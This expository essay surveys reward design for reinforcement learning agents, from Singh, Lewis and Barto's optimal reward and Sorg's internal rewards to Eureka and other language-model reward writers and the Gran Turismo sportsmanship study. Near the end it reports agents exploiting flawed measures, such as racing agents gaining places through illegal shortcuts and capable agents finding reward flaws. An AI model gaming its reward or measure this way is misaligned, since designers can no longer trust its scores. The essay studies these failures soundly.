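This test favours functions that behave like the one that failed, because no function agrees better with distance than distance itself. In the small walled grid, remaining path length leads directly to the exit because it differs from city-block distance behind the wall, but that difference would also make it score worse than city-block distance on the test.

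One could instead run a whole search with each function and see whether the search reaches the exit. This test is sound, but a search can simulate up to 100,000 robots, so testing 200 functions once each could take 20 million simulations. One run per function wouldn't be enough, either. Even the best methods succeeded in only 3% of runs on the second maze, so a good function would usually fail, just like a useless one. If every run fails, all the functions score the same, and the search for a function has the same bootstrap problem as the search for a controller.

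*New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2020) still lists, as future work, making the fitness of the objective functions depend on the solutions. But researchers in reinforcement learning had already been judging rewards by what agents achieve with them.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the measure by which the designer judges its life afterwards. They call this measure $F$ "fitness", but it represents the designer's goal and has no direct influence on what the agent learns. The optimal reward is

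$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;E[F(h)],$$

where $h$ is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in a randomly chosen environment. The learning algorithm is part of the definition, so the best reward for one agent may not be the best for another.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one life to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to $F$. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The agent learned with Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values.

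The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and thirsty. The table shows the best one.

| State | Added to the designer's measure | Best reward for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference is between the first two rows. Being thirsty lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, although the designer doesn't care about thirst. Every reward that outperformed the best hunger-only one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agent spent its time drinking and ate too little.

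An agent rewarded only for eating would also learn to drink given enough time, because Q-learning eventually finds the best policy. But it has only 75,000 steps, and it must discover by trial that visiting one corner makes food available in another. The penalty for thirst gives it a reason to look for water before it learns this. It still has to find the water in each new life.

A second experiment put the food in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for having a box half-open than for being hungry with no box half-open. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and began eating as soon as the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating didn't start learning to open boxes until then.

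No agent could have learned during the first half of its life, when there was no food, that opening boxes would later provide it. The search over rewards had this information because it compared complete lives, in which food eventually appeared. Comparing complete lives also made it possible to evaluate the reward functions, whereas SAFE could not evaluate its own. Some agents found food even with poor rewards, so the outcomes differed from one reward to another. If no agent ever completed a task, this method would have no differences in outcome to compare.

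### Why the gap can close

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) investigate when a designer should give an agent a reward different from the designer's own. They claim that a different reward can make up for an agent's limitations. They criticise the usual assumption that the two rewards should be the same, much as the 2018 editorial criticises treating the objective and the objective function as one.

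A simulated bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans by looking a fixed number of moves ahead, and sometimes it must look eight moves ahead to foresee eating the worm. A bird that can look only four moves ahead often sees no reward for any action and picks one at random.

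The researchers then searched for the best combination of the designer's reward and a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. The bonus made the bird explore the corridors systematically. It helped birds with intermediate planning depths, sometimes at least as much as looking two moves further ahead would have. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, since that bird ignores every reward. It also didn't help a bird that looked eight moves ahead, because the designer's reward was already the best for it.

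The last result holds because an agent without limits can always find the best behaviour for any reward. Giving it the designer's reward therefore produces the behaviour that the designer rates highest, and no other reward can do better. In the small walled grid, a robot that has a map and plans six moves ahead needs only a reward of 1 at the exit. If it plans five moves ahead, it can't see the reward from its starting square and needs some guidance. If it plans only one move ahead, it needs something like the remaining path length.

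Planning further ahead isn't always enough. In another experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on the same cell, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had checked. The table shows the number of worms eaten over 200,000 steps, calculated from the reported rates.

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1,200 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | 2 |
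| Learns from the best reward found | 14,900 |
| Remembers which places it has checked | 23,100 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than one acting at random. It probably kept returning to the place where it had found a worm, the one place where the next worm can't be. The best reward weighted the bonus almost seven times as heavily as the designer's reward, so it mostly rewarded the bird for doing what it hadn't done recently. Potential-based shaping could not have helped, at least with potentials based on what the bird sees. Shaping leaves the best plan unchanged, and the bird with the designer's reward was already following the best plan according to its faulty picture of the world.

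All of this assumes that the designer's reward correctly represents the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considers the case in which the designer writes down a mistaken reward. When an agent with a hand-written reward does badly, making the agent more capable will help if it was too weak to use a good reward, but may make things worse if the reward was wrong, because a more capable agent will find the flaw more reliably.

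### Rewards written by language models

Most reinforcement learning designers already search for reward functions by hand. In a survey cited in *Eureka*, 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were not as good as they could be.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, to design reward functions by trial and error. The researchers started from the optimal reward problem and required the reward to be a computer program. GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated robot task and a short description of the goal, and wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a controller with each one and measured the results with a fitness function supplied with the task. GPT-4 then received the best reward, its result, and a record of how each part of the reward had changed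 during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so a task could involve 400 reward functions.

The Eureka paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The detailed results show that this figure includes ties. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the experts' on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another, or 24 of 29 in total.

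Revising the best reward worked better than sampling more rewards. The best of 32 rewards that GPT-4 wrote at once was worse than the best after two rounds of 16. Performance on the first benchmark also fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 saw only the final measure instead of the training record. A good reward wasn't always enough. In the hardest task, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen only after it had practised turning the pen to given positions.

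The second benchmark's fitness function was pass or fail, which would have given a search over SAFE's functions little information to guide it. Eureka could use it because GPT-4's rewards were good enough for some controllers to succeed. For tasks like opening a door or catching an object, the language model could supply the knowledge of half-finished solutions that Toffoli's camera would require. Many of Eureka's rewards correlated little with the human-written ones, so it wasn't just copying what an expert would have written.

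Later systems have mostly changed how the search is organised. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the rewards in a tree and selects which branch to extend, and *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel searches different roles. The most computationally demanding step is still training a new controller to test each reward, and *RF-Agent* acknowledges that its method does not avoid this.

*EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, tries to reduce the amount of training needed by testing rewards in three stages. It first checks how well each reward ranks a set of recorded runs, then tries those that pass in simplified training, and finally trains complete controllers with the rewards that remain. The first check resembles the correlation test that failed in SAFE, and it could reject a useful reward for the same reason if the recorded runs are ranked by a misleading measure. The risk is smaller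 here because the final choice among the remaining rewards is based on full training.

A reward function written by a language model can also change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that the rewards its system generates are generally not potential-based, so their form doesn't guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. Evaluators therefore have to test the finished controllers to catch any reward that has changed the task.

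### Who judges the finished agent

Eureka relied on a fitness function that someone else had written, and that function can be wrong too. In one test, a person replaced the fitness function by watching a simulated humanoid learn to run and describing what to improve. The resulting gait was safer and more stable, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it, but selection by speed alone would have rejected it because it was slightly slower.

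Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used no fitness function. They wanted an agent for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship is hard to reduce to a number. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and the system trained an agent with each of those. A model that can interpret video then compared the agents in pairs and chose the best. One of the researchers watched that agent and wrote comments for the next round.

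They ran ten searches with each of two other versions. One wrote a single reward per round, so no choice was needed. The other kept the ten rewards and the automatic choice, but replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's. The table shows how many agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, and how many had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players and was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time.

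| Version | Within the limits | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The automatic judge agreed with human players on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the players agreed with one another (79%). Without the researcher's comments, only three agents raced acceptably, even though the same kind of judge was choosing among them. Choosing the better of two agents doesn't identify what is wrong with both of them and needs fixing in the next round. The comments may also have been unusually good, because they came from a member of the research team.

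The filter probably contributed little. It kept the rewards that best agreed with the judge's earlier choices, but it needed about 100 choices to do clearly better than guessing, and a search collected only 40. A working filter of this kind would save a lot of training. GT Sophy takes about ten days to train, so even if each run is cut to a fifth of that, the 20 agents in one search need roughly 40 days of machine time.

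*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the language model write the performance measures as well, using only a description of the task and the data from each run. A person no longer has to define success, but this removes an independent check. An error in the model's interpretation of the task can appear in both the reward and the measure, and the agent will then do well on both. The *Gran Turismo* researchers had to correct their own measure after noticing that some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. A measure based on collisions and finishing places would have rated those agents highly.
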